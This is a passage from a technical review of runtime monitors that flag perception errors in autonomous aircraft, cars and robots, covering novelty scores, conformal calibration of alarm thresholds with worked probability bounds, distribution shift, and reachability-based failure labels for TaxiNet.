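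| Monitor | AUROC | False-alarm rate at 95% recall |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest failure-free frames | 0.617 | 87% |
| Trained on failures, one frame | 0.686 | 82% |
| Trained on failures, four frames | 0.704 | 76% |

The novelty score carries some information about errors here, and the trained monitors are better, but none would make a good alarm by itself. At 95% recall, about 16% of the novelty score's alarms would be correct, compared with 18% for the best trained monitor and 15% for raising an alarm on every frame. Yatbaz and colleagues accordingly describe their monitor as an extra signal that takes little compute, not as a standalone safety mechanism.

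The detector's own confidence predicted errors worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.436. Yatbaz and colleagues suggest that frames with a missed object tend to contain more objects, which raises the highest detection confidence in the frame. A score can therefore indicate a lower risk of error when a busy scene is making errors more likely.

*Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) provides the closest comparison with measured errors for lanes. It studies LaneSegNet, a network that maps the lanes around a car, and predicts which frames will have a high Chamfer error, a measure of the distance between the predicted and true lines. A monitor trained on the network's internal features reached an AUROC of 0.780, while one that used only the network's outputs reached 0.825.

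Advani and colleagues found the same pattern for a planning network. A monitor trained on the network's internal features predicted large errors in the planned path with an AUROC of 0.868, while one that used the car's state, the driving command and the planned path reached 0.924. They conclude that predicting failures from internal features does not show that those features add information beyond what is in the inputs and outputs. For example, a sharp turn is visible in the planned path and may be harder to plan than a straight road, even in a familiar scene. A novelty score computed from a network's features should therefore have to outperform a simple monitor like the second one before engineers conclude that it detects anything more.

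## Calibrating a novelty score against measured errors

SelfOracle's threshold, like most of those described so far, comes from normal data alone, so it doesn't limit how many violations the monitor misses. Engineers who have recorded some violations can use those to set the threshold instead. With conformal prediction, about 20 recorded violations are enough to limit the expected share of missed violations to 5%, whichever novelty score the monitor uses. The guarantee assumes that future violations resemble the recorded ones, and it doesn't limit false alarms.

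### Ranking a new score among recorded ones

*Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) presents the method for warning systems, such as one that alerts a driver when another car is about to get too close. To apply it to a novelty score, engineers record M violations and compute the score of each. If a new violation is like the recorded ones, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all M + 1 scores, so it is among the k lowest with probability k/(M + 1).

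Suppose the monitor raises an alarm whenever a score reaches the k-th lowest recorded score. It then misses a new violation only if that violation's score is among the k lowest, so

P(missed violation) = k/(M + 1)

With 39 recorded violations and the second-lowest score as the threshold, the probability is 2/40, or 5%. Apart from the absence of ties, the argument requires no assumptions about the perception network or the distribution of the scores.

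It does assume exchangeability, which means that every order of the recorded violations and the new one is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are cards dealt from a shuffled deck, even though they are not independent. The two-worlds argument does not apply under exchangeability, because the assumption rules out a world in which the next violation differs systematically from those already measured.

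Luo and colleagues took only one example from each driving scene, because neighbouring video frames would break this assumption. Several new examples may still come from the same scene, as long as each one is exchangeable with the recorded data. Each violation then has at most the stated chance of being missed, but one miss may make another more likely. Luo and colleagues argue that this dependence matters little to an individual driver, who will rarely face more than one imminent collision, but matters more to a company with a large fleet.

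The same ranking argument works with normal data, but then it limits false alarms. For example, *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) sets its threshold at the highest score from 19 successful runs. A new successful run has a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding all of them, so the false-alarm rate is 5%. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) and *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) also calibrate on successful runs. Developers then do not need to collect failures, but they have no guarantee on the share of failures missed.

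### One score per run

A taxiing aircraft's monitor checks a new frame many times in each run, and those frames are not independent. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, deal with this by keeping only one score from each run:

1. Engineers carry out a set of runs in the conditions they expect, recording the true state, the network's estimate and the novelty score at every step.
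2. In each run, they find the first frame whose error lies outside the bound and keep its novelty score. Runs without a violation contribute nothing. This leaves M scores.
3. In operation, the monitor counts how many of the M scores are higher than the current one, adds 1 and divides by M + 1. It raises an alarm if the result is at most 1 − δ, where δ is a chosen risk setting.
4. At the first alarm, the vehicle switches to a fallback that doesn't need the camera, such as braking to a stop.

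The monitor therefore stays silent only when the current score is lower than nearly all the recorded ones.

Only the first violation matters, because the safety proof covers the run up to that point. The monitor fails only if it raises no alarm on any frame up to and including the first violation. This can't be more likely than raising no alarm on the frame where the violation occurs, so a guarantee for a single frame is enough.

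The bound is

P(missed violation) ≤ δ + 1/(M + 1) + TV

The second term allows for rounding to whole ranks. TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of first violations in the calibration runs and in operation. It can be above zero even in the same weather, because a different controller may take the aircraft to different places. Sinha and colleagues therefore collected their data with the controller they meant to deploy. During these runs, a supervisor with access to the true state triggered the fallback as soon as a violation occurred, which also kept the aircraft safe.

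Their controller always keeps a safe fallback available, so the same expression limits the probability that the aircraft leaves the runway. This limit is pessimistic because it treats every run as if it contained a violation. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the miss rate by the probability that a run becomes unsafe. If a third of runs contain a violation and the monitor misses 5% of those, about 1.7% of runs contain a missed violation.

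### How many violations it takes

To keep the total risk at or below a target α when conditions stay the same, engineers set δ = α − 1/(M + 1). δ is positive only if M is greater than 1/α − 1. With fewer violations, the monitor can meet the target only by raising an alarm on every frame.

| Target miss rate | Recorded violations needed |
|---|---|
| 20% | more than 4 |
| 10% | more than 9 |
| 5% | more than 19 |
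| 1% | more than 99 |
| 0.1% | more than 999 |

A direct count of ranks would allow exactly 19 violations for a 5% target, since 1/20 is 5%. The rounding term costs one more.

At a 5% target, the threshold for any M from 20 to 39 is the lowest recorded score, so it depends on a single run. If one of those violations happened on an ordinary-looking frame, the threshold falls into the range of ordinary scores and false alarms increase. Luo and colleagues found that about 30 unsafe examples were enough for good results at this target.

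Collecting violations takes much longer when they are rare. If one run in five contains a violation, collecting 20 takes about 100 runs, but if one run in 1,000 does, it takes about 20,000. The method is therefore better suited to conditions that engineers expect to be difficult than to the ordinary operation of a good network.

Luo and colleagues compare conformal prediction with the standard approach, which estimates a threshold's miss rate and adds a margin. The margin is the one Li and colleagues use for conformance, with M violations in place of n frames. At 95% confidence, it takes about 600 violations to shrink the margin to 5%. Conformal prediction needs 20, partly because its guarantee is weaker. Its 5% is an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have collected.

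Suppose engineers set the threshold at the lowest of 20 independent scores recorded during violations. The expected miss rate is 1/21, or 4.8%, but the actual rate depends on which 20 scores were recorded. The probability that the resulting monitor misses more than 5% of violations is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, and the probability that it misses more than 10% is 12%. To be 95% confident that this particular monitor misses at most 5%, engineers can use the lowest of 59 independent scores, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%. This stronger guarantee requires about three times as many recorded violations.

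The number of violations needed doesn't depend on the size of the perception network. Sun and colleagues also learn their inverse contracts from frames with known errors, but their theoretical error bound grows with the number of parameters in the network that produces the sets.

### The taxiing experiment

Sinha and colleagues tested their method in X-Plane with an aircraft taxiing at about 5 m/s. They trained a small perception network on 40,000 images from clear mornings. The error bound was 7 degrees in heading and 1.3 m in cross-track position, and the aircraft had to stay within 6 m of the centreline. The novelty score was the reconstruction error of an autoencoder trained on the same images.

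Every run started in clear weather. In about a third of the runs, visibility began to worsen after 13 to 19 seconds because of darkness, motion blur, image noise, rain, snow or a combination of these. The disturbance grew over five seconds to a random severity, from barely noticeable to almost blocking the view. The team used 100 runs for calibration and 900 for testing.

The share of missed violations stayed within the bound at every risk setting. The false-alarm rate, the share of violation-free runs in which the monitor triggered the fallback, was near zero for risk tolerances as low as 5%. In the runs shown for a 10% tolerance, the aircraft never left the runway. The team calculated that over 80% of the runs the fallback interrupted would have ended in failure without it.

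These results also imply that the network rarely, if ever, violated the bound on a familiar frame. A useful monitor at 5% needs at least 20 recorded violations, and only about 33 of the 100 calibration runs would have had bad weather, so the threshold was probably the lowest score among the recorded violations. For false alarms to be near zero, even that lowest score must have been higher than the scores of almost all frames in the harmless runs.

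The test conditions helped produce this agreement. Two thirds of the runs were clear throughout, so most harmless frames resembled the training images. In the others, the disturbance grew steadily, which would tend to raise the novelty score and the error together. Still, the monitor probably did more than detect bad weather. If a fifth of the bad-weather runs were too mild to cause a violation, a monitor that stopped the aircraft in any bad weather would have a false-alarm rate of about 9%. Calibration seems to have set the monitor to trigger at roughly the severity where the network starts to fail.

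The experiment doesn't show that one threshold would work equally well in each kind of weather, because Sinha and colleagues report the results for all kinds together. It also doesn't include a case like the runway intersection, which TaxiNet misread even though it had been trained on images of it.

### Useless scores and hidden groups

Calibration sets a threshold but doesn't change how the score ranks frames. If the score can't separate violations from harmless frames, the calibrated monitor meets its guarantee by raising an alarm on nearly every frame.

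Luo and colleagues calibrated a warning threshold for a robot that picks up objects, using a network's predicted probability of a successful grasp as the score. With a target miss rate of 5%, the system missed 5% of failed grasps and raised false alarms on 11% of successful ones. When they replaced the score with random numbers, the miss rate stayed within the target, but the false-alarm rate rose to between 90% and 95%. A random score has the same distribution for failures and successes, so a threshold that catches 95% of failures must also flag about 95% of successes.

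A weak score does only slightly better than a random one. The nearest-neighbour score that Yatbaz and colleagues tested on a lidar detector flagged 87% of harmless frames at 95% recall, and calibrating it to a 5% miss rate would produce about as many false alarms. Calibration is therefore a useful test of a novelty score, because a poor link between novelty and error shows up as a high false-alarm rate, which engineers can measure before deployment.

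Repeated checks raise the chance of interrupting a harmless run. If a threshold flags 1% of harmless frames and a run has 50 independent frames, the monitor interrupts 39% of harmless runs. Real frames are correlated, which lowers that figure, but the guarantee on missed violations doesn't limit how many harmless runs the monitor interrupts.

A monitor can also meet the guarantee while missing every violation of one kind. Suppose 4% of an aircraft's first violations happen at a runway intersection in clear weather, where the images look familiar, and the rest happen in heavy rain. A monitor that catches every violation in the rain and none at the intersection has a miss rate of 4%, which meets a 5% target. But it would not protect an aircraft that taxis only in clear weather. Luo and colleagues list guarantees for specific conditions, such as rain, as future work. One way to get them is to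 calibrate each condition separately, which takes more than 19 violations per condition for a 5% target.

### Violations unlike the recorded ones

The threshold depends only on the recorded violations, so the bound holds even if violations become more or less frequent, and engineers can seek out bad weather to collect them faster. The bound weakens if the violations in deployment differ from the recorded ones. If the total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.2, a 5% limit on missed violations becomes 25%.

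Feldman and colleagues measured this effect with a simulated quadcopter that sometimes crashed into pillars in the upper or lower half of a room. They calibrated a warning system on 25 crashes, targeting a 5% miss rate, then varied how often flights started in each half. When the calibration data included crashes in both halves, the miss rate stayed near 5% for every mix they tested, even where the theoretical bound was much higher. When the data included no crashes in the upper half, the miss rate rose steeply as more flights started there and came fairly close to the bound.

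For taxiing, this suggests that a monitor calibrated on both rain and snow may still work in a snowier winter than expected. This protection does not extend to new kinds of violations, such as those caused by reflections on a flooded runway. The monitor may catch these anyway if the images look very novel, but the calibration data provide no evidence that it will.

One extension, robust conformal prediction, allows for a shift of limited size. The version in *When Environments Shift* (2026) assumes that the old and new distributions are at most a distance r apart. If the distance is measured in total variation, engineers calibrate to a target of α − r instead of α. For a 5% target and a shift of up to 0.03, they would calibrate at 2%, which requires more than 49 violations. The shift has to be smaller than the target risk, so this method can't provide a 5% guarantee under a shift of 0.2.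 *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) describes similar restrictions. Engineers also have to choose r without having seen the new conditions.

Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, avoid assuming a limit on the shift by adjusting the risk setting during operation:

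δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + γ(δ − eₜ)

Here δ is the target risk, γ is a small step size, and eₜ is 1 if the latest prediction interval missed the true value and 0 otherwise. Each miss widens the next interval, and each success narrows it slightly. The average miss rate approaches the target however the data shift. With the team's values, δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the average after T steps is guaranteed to be within 181/T of the target. Guaranteeing an average within one percentage point of the target therefore takes about 18,000 steps, and many of the misses could cluster just after conditions change.

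This method needs the true value soon after each prediction. Lin and colleagues predict collisions and assume the monitor has the vehicle's exact state. A monitor of perception error usually lacks that information, although an aircraft might sometimes obtain it, for example when it passes a surveyed marker.

Other developers change the calibration data. *SAFECAST* (2026) trains and calibrates a robot-failure detector with contrast sets, which add deliberately varied examples, to prepare it for changes in images and instructions. *Uncertainty-Aware Vision-Based Autonomous Aerial Refueling* (2026) sets the error bound directly from recorded errors. Its calibration data come from seven runs and, as the paper notes, are not exchangeable with later flights. It keeps a random tenth of the samples from each run to spread them out in time. On one held-out flight, the bound contained 716 of 790 errors,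 or 90.6%, against a target of 90%. This result is encouraging, but the 790 samples come from a single flight and are far from independent.

### Combining novelty with other scores

A better score reduces false alarms without changing the guarantee. In another quadcopter experiment, Feldman and colleagues compared three scores calibrated on the same 25 crashes. The first was a plain novelty score, the distance to the nearest recorded safe state. The second measured closeness to the nearest recorded crash, and the third combined the two distances. All three kept the miss rate within its limit, but the combined score raised the fewest false alarms. The novelty score did poorly because many harmless flights started far from the recorded ones.

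The combined score also worked with camera images. A person watched 200 simulated flights towards a gate and stopped the 45 that seemed likely to miss it. The team tried several ways of compressing the images before measuring the distances between them. Principal component analysis, a simple linear method, gave fewer false alarms than an autoencoder or a large pretrained network, probably because the dataset was small. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) also combines nearest-neighbour classification with conformal prediction, in a proof of concept that warns test pilots of approaching danger.

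*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) combines novelty with the robot's uncertainty about its next actions and raises an alarm only if both are high, so the robot doesn't stop for an unfamiliar image that doesn't affect its decisions. The method sets its thresholds from successful runs, so its guarantee covers false alarms.

Requiring both scores to raise an alarm makes missed violations more likely. If each score alone misses 5% of violations, the pair can miss up to 10%. Engineers could calibrate each score to a 2.5% miss rate, which takes more than 39 violations, or merge the two into one score and calibrate that to 5%. They have to choose the merging rule without looking at the calibration violations. Otherwise, the recorded scores may be higher than those of new violations, and the ranking argument no longer holds.

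## Perception errors that matter to the closed loop

Calibration can limit how many violations a monitor misses, but it treats all violations as equal. The danger of an error also depends on how long it lasts, where the vehicle is and how the controller responds, so a violation can be harmless, while a run of errors within the bound can take a vehicle off the road. Some researchers therefore train monitors to predict failures of the whole system instead of perception errors.

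### Brief spikes and steady biases

The taxiing aircraft that Lin and colleagues studied moves at 5 m/s and leaves the runway if it strays 10 m from the centreline. Suppose its error bound is 1.3 m and 7 degrees. Their control law then gives these results for two perception errors:

| Perception error | Violation? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Position wrong by 3 m for 0.1 seconds, on the centreline | Yes | The aircraft drifts about 3 cm, then returns |
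| Heading read as 5 degrees too small throughout, starting 9.5 m from the centreline and pointing 10 degrees outwards | No | The aircraft reaches 10.05 m and leaves the runway |

The spike has little effect because the controller turns the aircraft slowly. An error of 3 m changes the turn rate by 0.039 radians per second, so an error lasting a tenth of a second changes the heading by only about 0.2 degrees. The steady error affects every steering command, and near the edge there is no room to recover. With accurate readings, the second aircraft would have turned back at about 9.93 m.

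### The system-level view

Sinha and colleagues argue that engineers should judge unfamiliar inputs by their effect on the whole robot. In one of their examples, a delivery drone fails to detect an unfamiliar kind of bird far away, or a tree nearby. Missing the tree is much more likely to cause a collision. They consider a network's uncertainty useful as a first step but not sufficient, because the consequences of an error depend on the robot and its current state.

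The timing of errors also matters. A drone could probably tolerate an occasional missed detection, but one trained on daytime images and flown at night may make errors on frame after frame. Sinha and colleagues ask how many consecutive misses cause a failure, and how a monitor could anticipate the failure early enough to act. They also point out that a robot can create unfamiliar inputs itself, for example by flying more aggressively than it did when engineers collected the training data. They describe much of this research area as open.

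The practical reason for this view is to avoid false alarms. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) holds that a monitor should ideally intervene only on hazardous errors, so that the vehicle remains available. *System-Level Safety Monitoring and Recovery for Perception Failures in Autonomous Vehicles* (Chakraborty, Feng and colleagues, 2024) likewise considers it impractical to trigger an emergency manoeuvre for every detected error. For example, failing to detect a parked vehicle far from the car's path needs no response, but failing to detect a pedestrian in front of the car does.

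The SPARQ monitor scores whether a car's planned path is safe given a suspected perception failure. On real driving scenes with simulated missed road users, it had a false-positive rate of 8.1% and a false-negative rate of 8.5%. But SPARQ doesn't detect the failure, so another monitor has to supply details such as the likely position and speed of a missed car. SPARQ can therefore filter an error monitor's alarms but can't replace that monitor.

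### Labels from reachability analysis

Somil Bansal's group, which also produced the study by Lin and colleagues, trained a monitor for TaxiNet that needs no error bound. *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers* (Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal, 2023) labels each image by whether the aircraft will leave the runway if it starts where the image was taken and TaxiNet keeps steering.

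Let ℓ(s) be the distance from state s to the runway edge, negative once the aircraft is off the runway. For a time horizon T, they compute

V(s) = the smallest value of ℓ along the aircraft's path from s over the next T seconds

The states with V(s) ≤ 0 form the backward reachable tube, the set of starting points from which the aircraft leaves the runway. An image is unsafe if its state lies inside the tube.

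The team placed a grid of about a million points over the possible positions and headings, rendered the image at each point and recorded TaxiNet's steering command. Solving a differential equation then gives V everywhere on the grid, which is faster than simulating a separate run from every starting point. A follow-up study, *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal, 2024), replaced the grid calculation with a neural network that covers several lighting and cloud conditions at once. This took about 15 hours, compared with an estimated 70 days for a million simulated runs.

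The new labels sometimes differ from error labels. From one starting point, TaxiNet's error was above the threshold, but the aircraft recovered and stayed on the runway. The aircraft eventually left the runway from another starting point, even though the error was below the threshold. Changing the threshold did not remove the mismatch.

Some unsafe labels have little to do with perception. If an aircraft is very close to the edge and pointing outwards, it can't turn back in time even with perfect readings. The label predicts that the aircraft will leave the runway, whatever the cause, so a detector trained on it may partly learn to recognise the runway's edge.

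The tubes also show that unusual conditions are not necessarily more dangerous. Overcast skies barely changed the tube, probably because the system averages and shrinks each image before the network processes it. In one part of the runway, TaxiNet confused a side marking with the centreline in the morning and steered off. At night the marking was too dim to cause this error, and the aircraft taxied safely from the same starting point. Elsewhere, darkness hid the centreline and caused a failure. An alarm on every night-time image would have correctly flagged this failure, but it would have been a false alarm where the aircraft taxied safely.

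### How the detectors compared

Gupta and colleagues trained an image classifier on 240,000 labelled images of three runways in the morning and at night, under clear and overcast skies. They tested it on late-afternoon images of those runways and two new ones. It detected 90–97% of unsafe images, and its accuracy was 90–98%.

The classifier in the 2024 study caught 98.0% of unsafe images on average, with an accuracy of 94.3%. A conformal threshold set for 99.5% recall raised the average to 99.2% but lowered accuracy to 89.8%. Recall fell slightly short of the target because the calibration images did not include the test conditions. On one new runway, at San Francisco, the classifier caught 99.9% of unsafe images, but 28–30% of its decisions were wrong, nearly all of them false alarms. Both classifiers also had trouble near the boundary of the tube, where almost identical images have different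 labels, and with yellow runway lines, which were absent from their training images.

The group compared this approach with three alternatives:

- **Error labels** marked some harmless states as unsafe and missed some dangerous ones. A detector trained on these labels had the same problem, but neither study gives its results.
- **An ensemble of five TaxiNets** agreed on wrong estimates in some dangerous states and disagreed in some harmless ones near the middle of the state space.
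- **SCOD**, tested only in 2024, looked more promising than the other two but still missed many failures, particularly in the left half of the state space.

Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that their detector outperforms the alternatives. Their comparison is weaker than that suggests, because it consists of maps of the states each method marks as unsafe, without recall or false-alarm rates for the alternatives. They also judge every method against the reachability labels, which only their own detector was trained on. The maps are good evidence that error and uncertainty differ from system failure, but they don't show how much worse the other monitors would perform in operation.

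The SCOD result doesn't contradict the near-perfect AUROC that Sharma and colleagues reported, because the two studies tested different things. Sharma and colleagues tested whether SCOD could predict large perception errors across a mix of morning and afternoon images, while Bansal's group tested whether it could predict departures from the runway at different positions within one environment.

Both studies also connected the detector to a simple fallback that slows the aircraft by 0.01 m/s for each flagged image. In the 2023 study, this reduced the share of starting states that led off the runway from 25.75% to 18.24%. In the 2024 study, the share fell to 14.83%. At the reported 25 images a second, stopping from 5 m/s would take 20 seconds, twice the 10-second horizon of the 2024 study. Part of the improvement may therefore be because slower aircraft had not yet reached the runway edge when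 the calculation ended.

### Alarms when performance drops

Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021), in *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, use the robot's measured performance. Each trial has a cost between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a failed grasp and 0 for a successful one. They train the robot's control policy with a method from statistical learning theory, called PAC-Bayes, that also gives an upper limit C on its expected cost in the training conditions. The limit holds with probability at least 1 − δ. After n trials in new conditions, they declare a harmful shift if

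average cost > C + √(ln(1/δ′)/(2n))

The square root allows for bad luck in a small number of trials. If the expected cost has not risen, the probability of a false alarm is at most δ + δ′.

For a robot arm trained to pick up mugs, C was 0.1 and δ was 0.01. With δ′ = 0.04, the limit on false alarms is 5%. After ten trials the threshold is 0.50, so at least six grasps must have failed for the detector to raise an alarm. After four trials, at least three must have failed. When the team replaced the mugs with bowls, the detector raised an alarm after four trials in simulation and three on the real arm.

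A drone experiment tested how the method responds to changes that barely affect performance. The team trained the drone to avoid obstacles, then rearranged them in a way that left its expected cost almost the same. The method detected a shift in 0.1% of test sets, each with ten environments. Of two standard novelty detectors, the one based on the policy network's softmax probabilities detected a shift in 100% of test sets, and the one based on its logits did in 98.6%. The environments had changed, so these detections were correct, but the change did not make the drone perform worse.

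The method can also detect problems that are not visible in the depth images that the policy uses. In tests with a real drone, it detected a strong wind from a fan.

The detector has these advantages because it waits for the outcome. The robot must complete several trials, and perhaps fail in some, before the detector can respond, so the detector can't warn about the next frame. It may also miss small losses of performance. Ten real flights with narrower gaps between obstacles were not enough to trigger an alarm. Farid and colleagues suggest using predicted costs in future, which would bring back the problem of predicting failure from the robot's inputs.

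### Steering error and driving success

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, tested whether networks with smaller errors drive better. They trained 45 networks to turn images directly into steering angles and measured each one's steering error on recorded drives. They then let each network drive in the CARLA simulator and compared its error with the share of trips it completed in a new town and new weather.

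The correlation between steering error and driving success had a strength of 0.39 for squared error and 0.61 for absolute error, which correspond to about 15% and 37% of the variation in driving success. These figures cover only the half of the results with the lowest steering error, and narrowing the range this way tends to weaken a correlation. Still, networks with similar errors differed widely in driving success. Two had squared errors of 0.0065 and 0.0066, but one completed 36% of its trips and the other 56%.

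Codevilla and colleagues explain that random errors may only make a car wobble around its path, whereas a consistent bias to one side eventually makes it crash. Yet adding up each network's errors over several steps, which should reveal a bias, did not improve the correlation with driving performance. Adding test images from cameras pointing left and right did improve it, from 0.39 to 0.77 for squared error. This suggests that a network has to steer well from positions that a good driver rarely reaches, because its own small mistakes will take it there.

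More recent results are mixed. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results for driving planners. Across seven planners, the distance between the planned path and the reference path in the test data had no significant correlation with driving quality. The paper reports a rank correlation of −0.36, although the seven pairs of values it lists give −0.14. A score that combines collisions, staying on the road and progress had a correlation of 0.90 with driving quality across eight planners. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025) found that as models of one family grew, their prediction errors and driving failures fell in similar ways. Errors may therefore predict driving quality well within one model family but poorly across different designs.

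All these studies compare averages for whole networks, so they can't show which individual errors were dangerous. They also measure errors in steering or planned paths rather than in estimated position. They still show that a lower average error is weak evidence of safer driving.

### Why a proof needs every violation

Engineers who rely on an error-bound proof have good reason to want an alarm on every violation, including harmless ones. The proof no longer applies to a run once the error exceeds the bound, so a runtime monitor can't use it to identify harmless violations. To dismiss a violation, engineers would need another argument that the vehicle remains safe, which amounts to a proof with a larger bound.

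The aircraft that left the runway because of a steady 5-degree error is consistent with a correct proof that uses a 7-degree error bound. Such a proof would exclude the aircraft's starting point from the set of safe states, R, because errors within the bound can push the aircraft off the runway from there.

To assign a reachability label, Bansal's group computes where the aircraft goes if TaxiNet makes the same errors as in the simulator. A "safe" label can therefore be wrong if an unexpected reflection causes a different error two seconds later. An error-bound proof, by contrast, covers that case as long as the error stays within the bound.

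The two approaches come closer together if the permitted error depends on the state. Let F(s, y) be the next state when the vehicle is in state s and the controller acts on reading y. The largest set of readings that the proof can accept at s is then

M*(s) = { y : F(s, y) ∈ R }

A reading outside M*(s) takes the vehicle out of R at the next step, so every alarm on such a reading would mark a real loss of the guarantee, though not necessarily an accident. Near the centreline, M*(s) can include large errors, such as the 3 m spike, but near the edge of R it excludes much smaller ones. The monitor still has to predict which readings fall outside M*(s) without access to s.

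*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite et al., 2025) takes a related approach based on measured errors. It divides the possible states into regions and uses conformal prediction to set a separate error bound for each, so that all the bounds hold together over a whole run with a chosen probability. In tests on a simulated car climbing a hill and a one-tenth-scale racing car, this narrowed the range of states that the vehicle might reach, compared with bounds that varied only with time. Tighter bounds make it easier to prove that a vehicle is safe, but harmless errors can then exceed them. Making each bound as large as the proof allows, even where the network's errors are usually smaller, would therefore reduce unnecessary alarms.
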